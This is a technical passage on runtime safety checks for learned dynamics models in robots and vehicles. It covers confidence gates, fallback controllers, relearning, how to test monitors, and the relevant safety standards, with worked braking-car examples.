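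The calculation has two weaknesses. First, λ falls for errors in either direction, even when the car brakes much better than predicted. Second, new measurements change the mean but can't increase the standard deviation unless the software also refits the settings of the Gaussian process, which Fisac and colleagues did only at each full update. Gusts that pushed the quadrotor alternately up and down by 3 m/s² would average out, so λ would stay high even if the range was only ±2 m/s².

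### The quadrotor tests

In one test, the quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m above the floor. It began with a cautious disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s². After 10 s of flight, the software fitted a Gaussian process to the data and calculated a new safe region, which it began to use at about 12 s. With so little data, the new disturbance range was too narrow and the new safe region was too permissive.

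The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the new range, λ fell, and the software made the quadrotor climb instead of following its path down to the floor. This happened several times before the software fitted another model to the first 20 s of data. The third safe region was larger than the first but smaller than the second, and the quadrotor flew on with no further low-confidence overrides. The gate had detected that the earlier relearned model was too confident by comparing it with measurements taken after the fit.

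The fan test mentioned earlier used a lighter quadrotor and a range of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the errors in normal flight. The fan stood on the floor, pointing slightly upwards, and the researchers turned it on about 45 s into the flight. The quadrotor had to use part of its thrust to stay level against the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion. It hit the ground repeatedly without the λ check but never with it. The software did not recalculate the safe region during this test, so the λ check alone prevented the crashes.

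The evidence is encouraging, but the comparison includes only one flight with the check and one without. The fan was also a favourable case because its effect increased as the quadrotor descended, so the first deviations appeared while the quadrotor still had enough height to respond. A disturbance that began suddenly just above the floor would have given much less warning.

### Why a doubted model can still give a useful action

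When λ falls below the limit, the software overrides the controller with an action calculated from the model that just failed the check. This can still work because the best action often depends less on the model than the safety value does. For the braking car, full braking is the best response whether the road allows a deceleration of 8 or 6 m/s², so the model's error changes only when the brake engages.

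Fisac and colleagues also prove that if the real disturbance is inside the range with probability λ, the safe action keeps the computed safety value from falling at that moment with a probability of at least λ. The true probability is usually higher, because some disturbances outside the range are harmless or helpful. This limited guarantee is another reason to set λ₀ high, since the guaranteed probability is 80% if the gate closes at 0.8 but only 50% if it closes at 0.5.

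The quadrotor can stay safe indefinitely even if the model is wrong in some states. If its safety value is 5, the value has to pass through every level between 5 and zero before it can become negative. If the disturbance stays inside the range at all states where the value is 3, the safe action can keep the value from dropping below 3, however wrong the model is elsewhere. Overriding early helps because it leaves more levels at which the safe action could stop the decline.

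The researchers define a second measure of confidence, the probability that at least one such level exists. Calculating it requires a joint probability over many states, but the available numerical methods were efficient only up to about 25 states. The quadrotor therefore used λ, which covers only the current state.

The safe action fails if the error in the model changes which action is best. Suppose the braking car can also swerve, and has to move 2 m sideways to clear an obstacle 15 m ahead. The model predicts a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², so the swerve should take 0.71 s and 14.1 m of road, and the software chooses to swerve. On the wet road, the car reaches only 6 m/s² and needs 16.3 m, so it hits the edge of the obstacle at a forward speed of 20 m/s. Full braking would have reduced the impact speed to 14.8 m/s. An engineer can check for such cases in advance by calculating the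 safe action under several plausible models. If they all give the same action, the override doesn't depend on which of them is right.

The safe action can also fail if the disturbance is stronger than the actuators can counter, or if the measured state is wrong. A quadrotor that overestimates its height by 1 m may start an otherwise sound recovery too late.

### Staying where the model is accurate

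Some machines can avoid situations where the model is inaccurate. In *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022) train a second model to predict how far the dynamics model's prediction will be from the real result for a given state and action. The planner may use the dynamics model only for states and actions whose predicted deviation is below a maximum, d_max. They call this set the model precondition. Their robot arm had to place steel rods in a box or a drawer, and the rods could rotate in the gripper or slip out of it.

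The robot has several dynamics models, including simple equations and a slower physics simulator. For each step of a plan, it can use the fastest one whose precondition is met. If no model qualifies, the planner discards that step and looks for another way to the goal. The second model predicts the size of the deviation, not only whether it is acceptable, so it can be used for tasks with different values of d_max.

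Underestimating the deviation is worse than overestimating it, because it can lead the robot to execute an unreliable plan. The training loss therefore has different weights for the two cases:

c₁ max(0, d − d̂)² + c₂ max(0, d̂ − d)², with c₁ > c₂.

Here d is the real deviation and d̂ is the predicted one. Suppose the deviation in some situation is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The best prediction is 0.5 if the weights are equal and 0.8 if c₁ is four times c₂. If d_max is 0.6, the planner would accept the situation with a prediction of 0.5 and reject it with a prediction of 0.8.

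In LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, the rule also allows for uncertainty about the deviation. A Gaussian process predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the planner accepts an action only if

μ + βσ < d_max.

The researchers used β = 2 and d_max = 0.1. An action with a predicted deviation of 0.06 passes if σ is 0.01 but fails if σ is 0.03.

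They tested this on a robot arm that waters a plant, using a model that ignores the plant. Water poured from above the leaves often behaved differently from the prediction, while pours from below them could reach the pot without spilling. The paper reports an improvement of about 80% after four real training runs, but each evaluation on the real robot used only five pouring problems.

To learn where a model fails, the robot has to visit some of the states where the model is wrong. LaGrassa and colleagues began training with β close to −2, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes, and gradually raised it to 2. Early runs could therefore spill water. A car manufacturer could collect similar data on a closed test track, but not on public roads.

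Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter applies the same idea to backup plans. Every step of the plan must stay where the model's estimated uncertainty is below a limit, and the limit gets stricter for later steps. The plan must also end in a region where a simple controller is known to be safe. For the simulated pendulum, this region consisted of low-speed states within 30 degrees of the lowest point, and the controller applied no torque.

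If the filter can't find a new 20-step plan, it already has a fallback in the remaining 19 steps of the previous one. It follows those steps, correcting them as new measurements arrive, until the pendulum reaches the end region.

But the previous plan came from the same model. If the model is uncertain only about the next movement, the previous plan is still good. If rain has changed the road without changing any of the model's inputs, the estimated uncertainty stays low and both plans are wrong. A model precondition has the same problem if the second model's inputs don't reveal the change.

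Avoidance also has to begin early. A car can avoid needing to brake hard by driving more slowly or leaving a larger gap, but it has to do this before a pedestrian steps into the road.

### Relearning from recent data

If the change is lasting, the system can fit a new model. The SL1-Simplex system of Mao and colleagues does this when a car is on a surface that none of the stored models covers. Its safe controller takes over when the estimated uncertainty is large, or when the car is at the edge of its safe region and moving outwards. If the sensors also identify the surface as unknown, the safe controller starts using the newly learned model.

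The learning process runs in parallel with both controllers, so that a model is available as soon as the system needs one. Mao and colleagues warn that the car could otherwise lose control while the software collects data. But even when running in parallel, the software can't collect data from a road before the car reaches it.

In the main test, apparently run in simulation, a 1:5 scale AutoRally truck drove from dirt and grass onto snow. The sensors were assumed to detect the snow in advance, so the software reduced the target speed from 10 to 1 m/s when the truck was still 7 m away. Once on the snow, the truck needed 2 s of data, or 200 readings, before it had a new model. It travels 2 m in that time at 1 m/s, but would travel 20 m at 10 m/s. With the new model in use, the target speed rose to 3.9 m/s.

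The truck reached its target speeds, and the slip of all four wheels stayed within the limits. A version of the safe controller without relearning failed on the snow. The test is good evidence that a new model helped, but slowing down gave the system time to learn it. Without advance detection of the snow, the system would have needed another way to handle those 2 s.

The theory behind the learning method gives the number of readings needed to keep the model's error within a chosen limit at a chosen confidence. For the snow, Mao and colleagues chose a limit of 0.9 and a confidence of 70%, which allows a 30% chance that the error is larger than 0.9. The error is measured over a matrix of four coefficients, two of which were about 17 in size and the other two about 0.24 and 0.52. An error of 0.9 hardly matters for the large coefficients but could reverse the sign of the small ones. The error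 limit alone is therefore weak evidence that the new model is good enough for a safety component.

Frequent switching between models can cause instability even if the car is stable with each of them. Each switch may change the target speed and so cause a sudden jump in the tracking error. Mao and colleagues therefore require a minimum dwell time between switches. Put simply, if a switch can multiply a measure of the error by J, and the controller reduces this measure at a rate r, the dwell time has to be longer than

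ln(J)/r.

If a switch can triple the measure and r is 2 per second, the minimum dwell time is 0.55 s. A test of the safe controller on grass used 0.5 s. The dwell time should apply to switches between models or back to the main controller, but it must not delay a switch needed to prevent harm.

### Checking a relearned model on new data

A new model can fit its training data perfectly and still be dangerous. Suppose the braking car relearns its model on the wet road from gentle braking only. At a quarter of full pressure, the car slows at 2 m/s², and a straight line through the data predicts 8 m/s² at full pressure. The line has zero training error, but the car can slow at only 6 m/s² on that road. SL1-Simplex carries a similar risk because its learning method assumes a constant control input while it collects data.

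The new model therefore has to pass the check on data that was not used to train it. The software can run the model in the background, compare its predictions with new measurements, and leave the fallback in control until the model passes. The test data should come from separate stops, because the steps within one stop are too alike. The data also has to include hard braking, because only a hard stop would reveal the 2 m/s² error in the example.

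A few good stops are weak evidence that dangerous errors are rare. If the new model makes no dangerous error in 59 independent stops, the rate of such errors is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 stops without a dangerous error. A single car will rarely make that many stops on one wet day, so a model learned on the road should keep a larger margin than one tested by the manufacturer.

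Everything calculated from the old model also needs to be recalculated, including the threshold, which reflects the old model's errors, and the safety value, which was solved for the old dynamics. The second safe region in the quadrotor test shows that a new safety value can be too permissive even if it is calculated correctly.

Relearning is the wrong response if the model was not at fault. If a speed sensor is failing, the new model will learn to reproduce the sensor's faulty readings. If a brake pump is weak, the new model may predict the weak braking correctly, but the pump still needs repair. The separate comparisons that identify the cause of a drift alarm should therefore come before any relearning.

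*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains a safety filter in rounds. Each round trains a dynamics model on recorded data, then trains the filter entirely inside that model. The filter must pass an evaluation before it protects the real system. If it fails, training continues. Once it passes, the main controller collects new data with the filter in place, and the next round begins with a better model.

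The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the system is safe and the model's uncertainty is low enough, and a large penalty if either condition fails. As more data are collected, the region of low uncertainty expands, and the filter allows more actions. The paper reports at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than with established methods in simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot.

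The filter's learned value also gives a lower limit on the expected time until it fails. If γ is the discount factor and Q the value, the limit in steps is

ln[(1 − Q(1 − γ))/2] / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, Q lies between −100 and 100. A value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 80 means at least 229. But Q is learned inside the model, so these step counts apply only within the model. For the same reason, an evaluation inside the model can reject a badly trained filter, but showing that the model is right requires real measurements.

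### Reopening the gate

If the same limit closes and reopens the gate, noise can make it switch often. The three-step check for the braking car closes the gate at an error of 0.2 m/s. If the real error is exactly 0.2 m/s, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the limit, so the gate changes state at about half the checks.

A stricter limit for reopening prevents this. Suppose the gate reopens only after five separate checks in a row show errors below 0.1 m/s. With a real error of 0.2 m/s and noise of 0.07 m/s, a single check passes 8% of the time, and five in a row pass about three times in a million. If the model is right again, a single check passes 92% of the time and five in a row pass 66% of the time, so the gate usually reopens soon.

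Fisac and colleagues use the same threshold, λ₀, for overriding the main controller and for returning control to it. Because the software calculates λ for the current state, the main controller can regain control when the quadrotor climbs to a height where the model fits, and lose it again on the next descent. This keeps interventions short, which was one of their aims. But in an earlier test without the λ check, control switched rapidly back and forth at the edge of the quadrotor's safe region. The main controller started untrained and let the quadrotor fall, and for about 40 s the overrides left that controller little chance to learn. Setting the threshold for returning control above λ₀, or requiring a minimum time between switches, would reduce such switching but make interventions longer.

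The evidence for reopening the gate has to come from the manoeuvre that closed it, which for the braking car is hard braking. But while the gate is closed, the car drives more cautiously and brakes hard less often, so this evidence becomes scarce. Similarly, the quadrotor that stayed away from the fan could not have found out whether someone had turned the fan off.

After a failed check, the car can gather new evidence about the model by braking hard for a moment on a clear, straight road with nobody behind it, or it can accept evidence from other sources, such as cars that have recently braked hard on the same road. Relying on the model again after a fixed time is a poor substitute, because waiting does not fix problems such as worn tyres.

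### Fallbacks that do not need the model

The ideal fallback is safe whether the learned model is right or wrong. It can use another model, as long as that model doesn't share the learned model's faults. The braking car could fall back on a fixed deceleration of 4 m/s², which an engineer chose as a cautious value for wet roads. At 20 m/s, the brake would then have to engage 55 m before an obstacle. If the car slows to 14.1 m/s, it can stop within 25 m, so the brake can again engage at 30 m. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would have to slow to 7.1 m/s to stop in the same distance, so the fixed value needs its own check.

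The system also has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the gate closes when the obstacle is 35 m away and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The cautious rule requires 55 m, so the car brakes at once and stops after 33.3 m on the wet road. If the software had waited until the learned model's braking point at 30 m, the car would have crashed.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of handing over control. A safety filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out the actuators. Its calculation may also fail or take too long.

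A blending design instead mixes the two controllers' commands,

u = (1 − w) × main command + w × fallback command,

and raises w from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. The transition is smooth, but the mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, equal weights send the vehicle straight into it. Predicting all possible future states at every step avoids this, but the calculation may be too slow for an onboard computer.

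Jäger and colleagues therefore prefer the Simplex architecture with several fallback controllers instead of one. They calculate each controller's region of attraction in advance, which is the set of states from which it reliably brings the system back. During operation, the software assembles the region that applies to the current conditions and chooses a suitable fallback. Because one fallback may be able to recover from states that another cannot, the main controller can stay in control for longer.

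In tests with a small wheeled robot that followed a path, the decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a learned controller made errors. The fallback doesn't depend on the learned model, but its regions still come from equations for the robot's motion. If a wet floor invalidates those equations too, the fallback and the learned model can fail together.

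Handing control to a person removes the dependence on the model, but it takes time. Fisac and colleagues note that handovers to pilots are notorious for causing accidents. If a driver needs 1.5 s to react, a car at 20 m/s travels 30 m in that time, which is the full distance at which the system would have braked using the learned model. The car should therefore start slowing down as it alerts the driver.

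Stopping is the simplest fallback for a rover in an empty warehouse, because holding still requires no prediction. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so it should first move to the hard shoulder if it safely can. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to be a condition it can maintain, such as level flight well above the ground.

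## Testing whether the check itself works

The check can fail by accepting a model that is dangerously wrong or by rejecting one that is fine. It can also correctly reject a model, but too late for the fallback to help. Zheng and colleagues point out that tests of a model's accuracy give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system, so engineers have to test the check together with the fallback and the machine.

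### What to measure

Engineers should count false alarms per hour of operation, not per check. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports false-alarm rates between 0.4% and 1% for an automatic brake in a driving simulation. The simulation ran at ten steps a second, so these rates amount to 144 to 360 false alarms an hour if each step with an alarm counts separately.

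A missed failure occurs when the model's error exceeds the tolerance but the gate stays open. The miss rate should be calculated only over cases where the error exceeds the tolerance, since including thousands of harmless stops would make any gate look good. The braking car's tolerance depends on its speed, so each case should be judged against the tolerance for its own situation.

Warning time is the time between the alarm and the last moment the fallback can succeed. On the wet road, the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the gate closes when the obstacle is 40 m away, the car has 6.7 m to spare, or 0.33 s. If the software and brakes take 0.5 s to respond, braking starts 30 m before the obstacle and the car hits it at 6.3 m/s. An average warning time can hide such cases, so engineers should also look at the shortest warning times.

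A check that always rejects the model never misses a failure, but the machine may then get little done. Tests should therefore count unfinished tasks and lost time as well as missed failures.

The most important measure is how much harm the gate prevents when it controls the machine, compared with the same situations without it. A count of collisions is too coarse because it doesn't show whether the gate made them less severe. The comparison also has to include harm the gate causes, for example when a false alarm makes the car brake and another car hits it from behind.

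### Four kinds of test

No single test can supply all these measures, so a test plan needs several kinds:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | False alarms with real noise, roads and traffic | What happens after an intervention |
| Injected changes | The smallest error the gate detects, and how soon | Whether real changes look like the injected ones |
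| Closed-loop simulation | Collisions, delays and recoveries after interventions | Whether the simulator behaves like the machine |
| Track tests | How the real tyres, brakes and sensors respond | Rare conditions and those too dangerous to stage |

In a replay test, the engineer feeds recorded data through the software and notes when the gate would have closed. To inject a change, the engineer might edit a recorded stop so that the car slows at 6 m/s² instead of 8, then vary the size of the error to find the smallest one the check detects. On a track, the engineer can make the same kinds of changes physically, with a wet surface, 300 kg of ballast or an added delay in the brake command. The engineer needs to test friction, load and delay together as well as separately, because two changes that are harmless alone can exceed the tolerance when combined.

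### What replay cannot show

Once the gate intervenes during replay, the log no longer matches what the car would have done. Suppose the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. After one second, the car would be travelling at 16 m/s and would have covered 18 m, but the recorded car is still travelling at 20 m/s and has covered 20 m. All later distances and camera images in the log also come from the trip without the intervention, so replay can't show whether the car would stop in time, how the driver behind would react, or whether the gate would reopen when it should.

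In a simulator, the engineer can rerun the trip with the safety component switched on, but an early false alarm may slow the car so much that it never meets the original hazard. The component then seems to have prevented a crash, even though it never had to respond to that hazard.

Terrosi and colleagues avoided this by recording each simulated trip without their automatic brake and then replaying the same driving commands with it. They logged every alarm but let the brake act only in the last 2 s before the recorded crash. The car covers 27.8 m in 2 s at its top speed of 50 km/h. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 12.1 m to stop, which leaves about 1.1 s to detect the hazard.

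This method gives a fair count of prevented crashes, but it classifies every alarm before the last 2 s as false, even if it was an early warning of the real hazard. It also leaves out crashes that false alarms would cause, because the brake can't act on those alarms. Counting those crashes would require a closed-loop simulation that continues after each intervention.

### The PushT study

Injected changes can favour one detector over another. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* compares alarm scores on recordings of PushT, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Each window covers 3.2 s and contains only the pusher's positions and the target positions it received. An ensemble of five networks predicts the pusher's next position from its current position and target.

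The test used 700 unaltered windows and 5,250 altered ones. It applied six kinds of alteration, such as delaying the positions or reversing the order of some targets, each at five strengths. The comparison uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered window scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Alarm score | AUC |
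|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.982 |
| Prediction error divided by ensemble disagreement | 0.972 |
| Combined score | 0.957 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.828 |
| Jumps in position | 0.592 |

The combined score is the largest of three numbers: the jumps in position, the jumps in the targets, and the prediction error divided by ensemble disagreement. It ranked 4.3% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 1.8% for plain prediction error. Taking the maximum can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose an unaltered window with a fast but normal movement scores 0.3 for error and 0.9 for jumps, and an altered window scores 0.8 for error and 0.2 for jumps. Error alone ranks them correctly, but the maximum ranks the unaltered window higher. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* recommends choosing the alarm score by its performance on the intended task and logging the other scores for diagnosis.

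The result is weak evidence about gates in general. It comes from one run with one split of the data, and the windows are not independent. Each alteration changed either the positions or the targets but not both, which creates the kind of mismatch that prediction error measures. The altered windows were also edited recordings, not live predictions that had gone wrong.

An AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold. In the test, 88% of the windows were altered, whereas dangerous model errors on the road should be rare. If they occur in one stop in 1,000, and a gate detects 95% of them but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other stops, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

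### Varying what training held fixed

Engineers can easily choose test conditions that resemble those used in development, and the results then look too good. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a controller for J-turns, in which a car drives backwards, spins 180 degrees and continues forwards. The controller's reported success rate was 90.11%, but its developers had evaluated it only on dry asphalt from one starting condition.

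The researchers ran 1,152 simulated trials. They varied the weather, the pause before the manoeuvre, the reverse speed at which the car starts to turn, and the angle at which it starts to counter-steer. They also varied the time of day and the length of the run after the manoeuvre, neither of which should affect the result. A trial passed if the car turned within 10 degrees of 180 and had stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed back control. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed.

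The figure overstates the effect of physical conditions, because many trials used poor values for the speed and angle at which the controller switches phases. With the best pair of values, 56% of trials passed. A quarter of those trials began 0.5 s after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably while it was still settling on its suspension, and none of them passed. Of the rest, 75% passed. The effect of weather is less clear. In fog, 4.9% of trials passed, compared with 22.6% in rain, but the cars in fog were already rolling at the start.

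The choice of success measure also mattered. The simulator's own score counted any turning after the manoeuvre and allowed an error of 25 degrees. One pair of settings scored best, with a success rate of 54.2%, although none of its trials completed the turn during the manoeuvre. A gate can also look good if engineers judge it by the error score they used to tune it, so the final test should use a separate outcome such as stopping distance.

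The researchers then performed two J-turns with a real car, at a low speed where the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn safely. Both succeeded, and the angles agreed well with the simulation, but the forces did not. The simulated peak sideways acceleration averaged 17 m/s² in successful trials, about twice what the tyres could produce at the stated friction, while the real peaks were 1.6 and 4.9 m/s². The simulated car also rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one. For the braking car, a simulator with errors like these could be used to test whether the gate's switching logic works, but not whether the car stops in time.

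### Testing again after further training

A result for one version of a controller may not hold for the next. Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved it at five stages of training. They tested each version on 2,400 trips with the same automatic brake, which used laser distance measurements and no machine learning. The table compares the second and fifth versions:

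| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the brake | Share prevented by the brake | Crashes per km with the brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove more safely without the brake, but its remaining crashes were harder for the brake to prevent. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26% less often than the second version when neither used the brake, but 18% more often when both did. An engineer who reused the brake's earlier success rate would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate, averaged over all traffic conditions, by 39%.

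These cars crashed at least once every few kilometres, so the numbers don't apply to real vehicles. The test also covers only one training history. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

The same could happen when engineers improve a dynamics model. If retraining on new data corrects the model's errors in gentle braking, the remaining errors may all be in full braking, where the gate gets the least evidence. The new model would be wrong less often, but the gate would miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test of the complete system after every update to the model or the controller.

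### How many trials are enough

A gate that misses nothing in a test may still have a considerable miss rate. If its true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the check misses nothing in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 13.9%. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, the same number as for a relearned model, or 473 trials with one miss. When there are no misses in n trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. The two successful J-turns on the real car are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at the same confidence level.

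A similar rule applies to false alarms. If they occur independently at a constant rate, it takes about 3,000 hours of logs with no false alarms to show that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

Only cases where the model is dangerously wrong count towards the miss rate. If that happens in one stop in 1,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 ordinary stops to collect 300 cases, so most of them have to come from injected changes. The cases also have to be independent, so they can't all come from stops on one wet afternoon.

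The tests also have to include injected errors close to the tolerance. Suppose someone sets the braking car's three-step threshold at 0.4 m/s, equal to the tolerance, instead of 0.2 m/s. The gate then misses half of all errors at the tolerance. But if every test injects an error of 2 m/s², the three-step error is 0.6 m/s, and the gate misses only about 0.2% of cases. It would pass 300 such tests without a miss about half the time.

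### Combining confidence in several assumptions

The braking car's safety depends on accurate speed and distance readings as well as on the dynamics model. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for combining such conditions.

In this method, engineers first prove that the system is safe under certain assumptions and write those assumptions as a logical formula, such as "the distance reading is accurate and the braking model is within its tolerance". They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Finally, they combine the estimates with a rule that matches the formula.

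The formula can depend on the situation. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. The accuracy of the vehicle's measured distance to an obstacle matters only if the vehicle has detected one.

The simplest way to estimate the probability that two assumptions both hold is to multiply their confidences. If the confidence is 0.9 for the distance reading and 0.8 for the braking model, the product is 0.72. This is correct if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, so the product is off by at most 0.08. Dependence matters more for backup sensors. If the car needs only one of two speed sensors and each works with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works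 is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if they always fail together.

The individual estimates also have to be calibrated, so that when a monitor gives a confidence of 0.8, the assumption holds in 80% of cases. Ruchkin and colleagues replace each raw estimate m with

1/(1 + exp(c × ln(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

where c and d come from data in which the engineers know whether the assumption held. With c = −1 and d = 0, nothing changes. With d = 1, an estimate of 0.9 falls to 0.77. A setting in the fitting procedure can penalize overconfidence more than excessive caution.

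If the safety proof is valid and its list of assumptions is complete, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. Therefore, if the combined confidence overestimates the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it also overestimates the probability of safety by at most e.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems: a car that is too weak to climb a hill without building up speed, and an underwater vehicle. In both, one monitor checked the system's state and another checked whether its behaviour fitted the dynamics model. The table shows how well each score separated safe from unsafe outcomes:

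| Score | AUC for the car | AUC for the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Dynamics monitor | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.807 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.821 |

Combining scores helped here, unlike in the PushT study. Each monitor covered a different assumption, so it could detect problems that the other missed. Multiplying their confidences suits the requirement that both assumptions hold better than averaging does. If one confidence is 1 and the other is 0, the safety proof certainly doesn't apply, and the product is correctly 0, but the average is 0.5.

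The product was still overconfident for the car. In its worst range of estimates, the predicted chance of safety was 18 percentage points too high, and the stronger penalty for overconfidence hardly changed this. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such scores as an early warning rather than as the final decision about safety.

### What the standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by an inadequate function, even if no part is broken. A braking model that is wrong on a wet road is an example. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262, so altered speed readings or a failed brake pump would need a separate analysis. It is also not intended for existing functions with well-established tests, such as airbags and stability control.

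ISO 21448 provides guidance and a framework for arguing that a system is safe. It includes sections on evaluating the remaining risk, recommending release, and observing the system in operation. For a gate, closed-loop tests and trial counts could support the risk evaluation and the release recommendation, and records of alarms and missed errors could support the observation in operation. The standard has been due for revision since October 2025.

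ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) deals with runtime monitors, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The design resembles Simplex, with the untrusted part called the complex function and the safe controller called the recovery function. The engineer first defines the aircraft's safe limits and then derives the monitor's trigger threshold from them, much as the braking car's threshold depends on its tolerance. The system counts as covering a situation only if both the monitor and the recovery function cover it.

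The monitor and the recovery function need as much safety evidence as the aircraft's safety assessment requires. ASTM also says that they may not directly use and trust anything without that evidence. A learned dynamics model inside the monitor would therefore need its own evidence or an independent check before the monitor could rely on it.

ASTM lists easier updates as an advantage of the design, because engineers can change the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The results of Terrosi and colleagues are a reason for caution, because an update can change which failures must be handled even if the monitor and recovery function stay the same. Earlier tests may then no longer show how many failures the monitor and recovery function can prevent.
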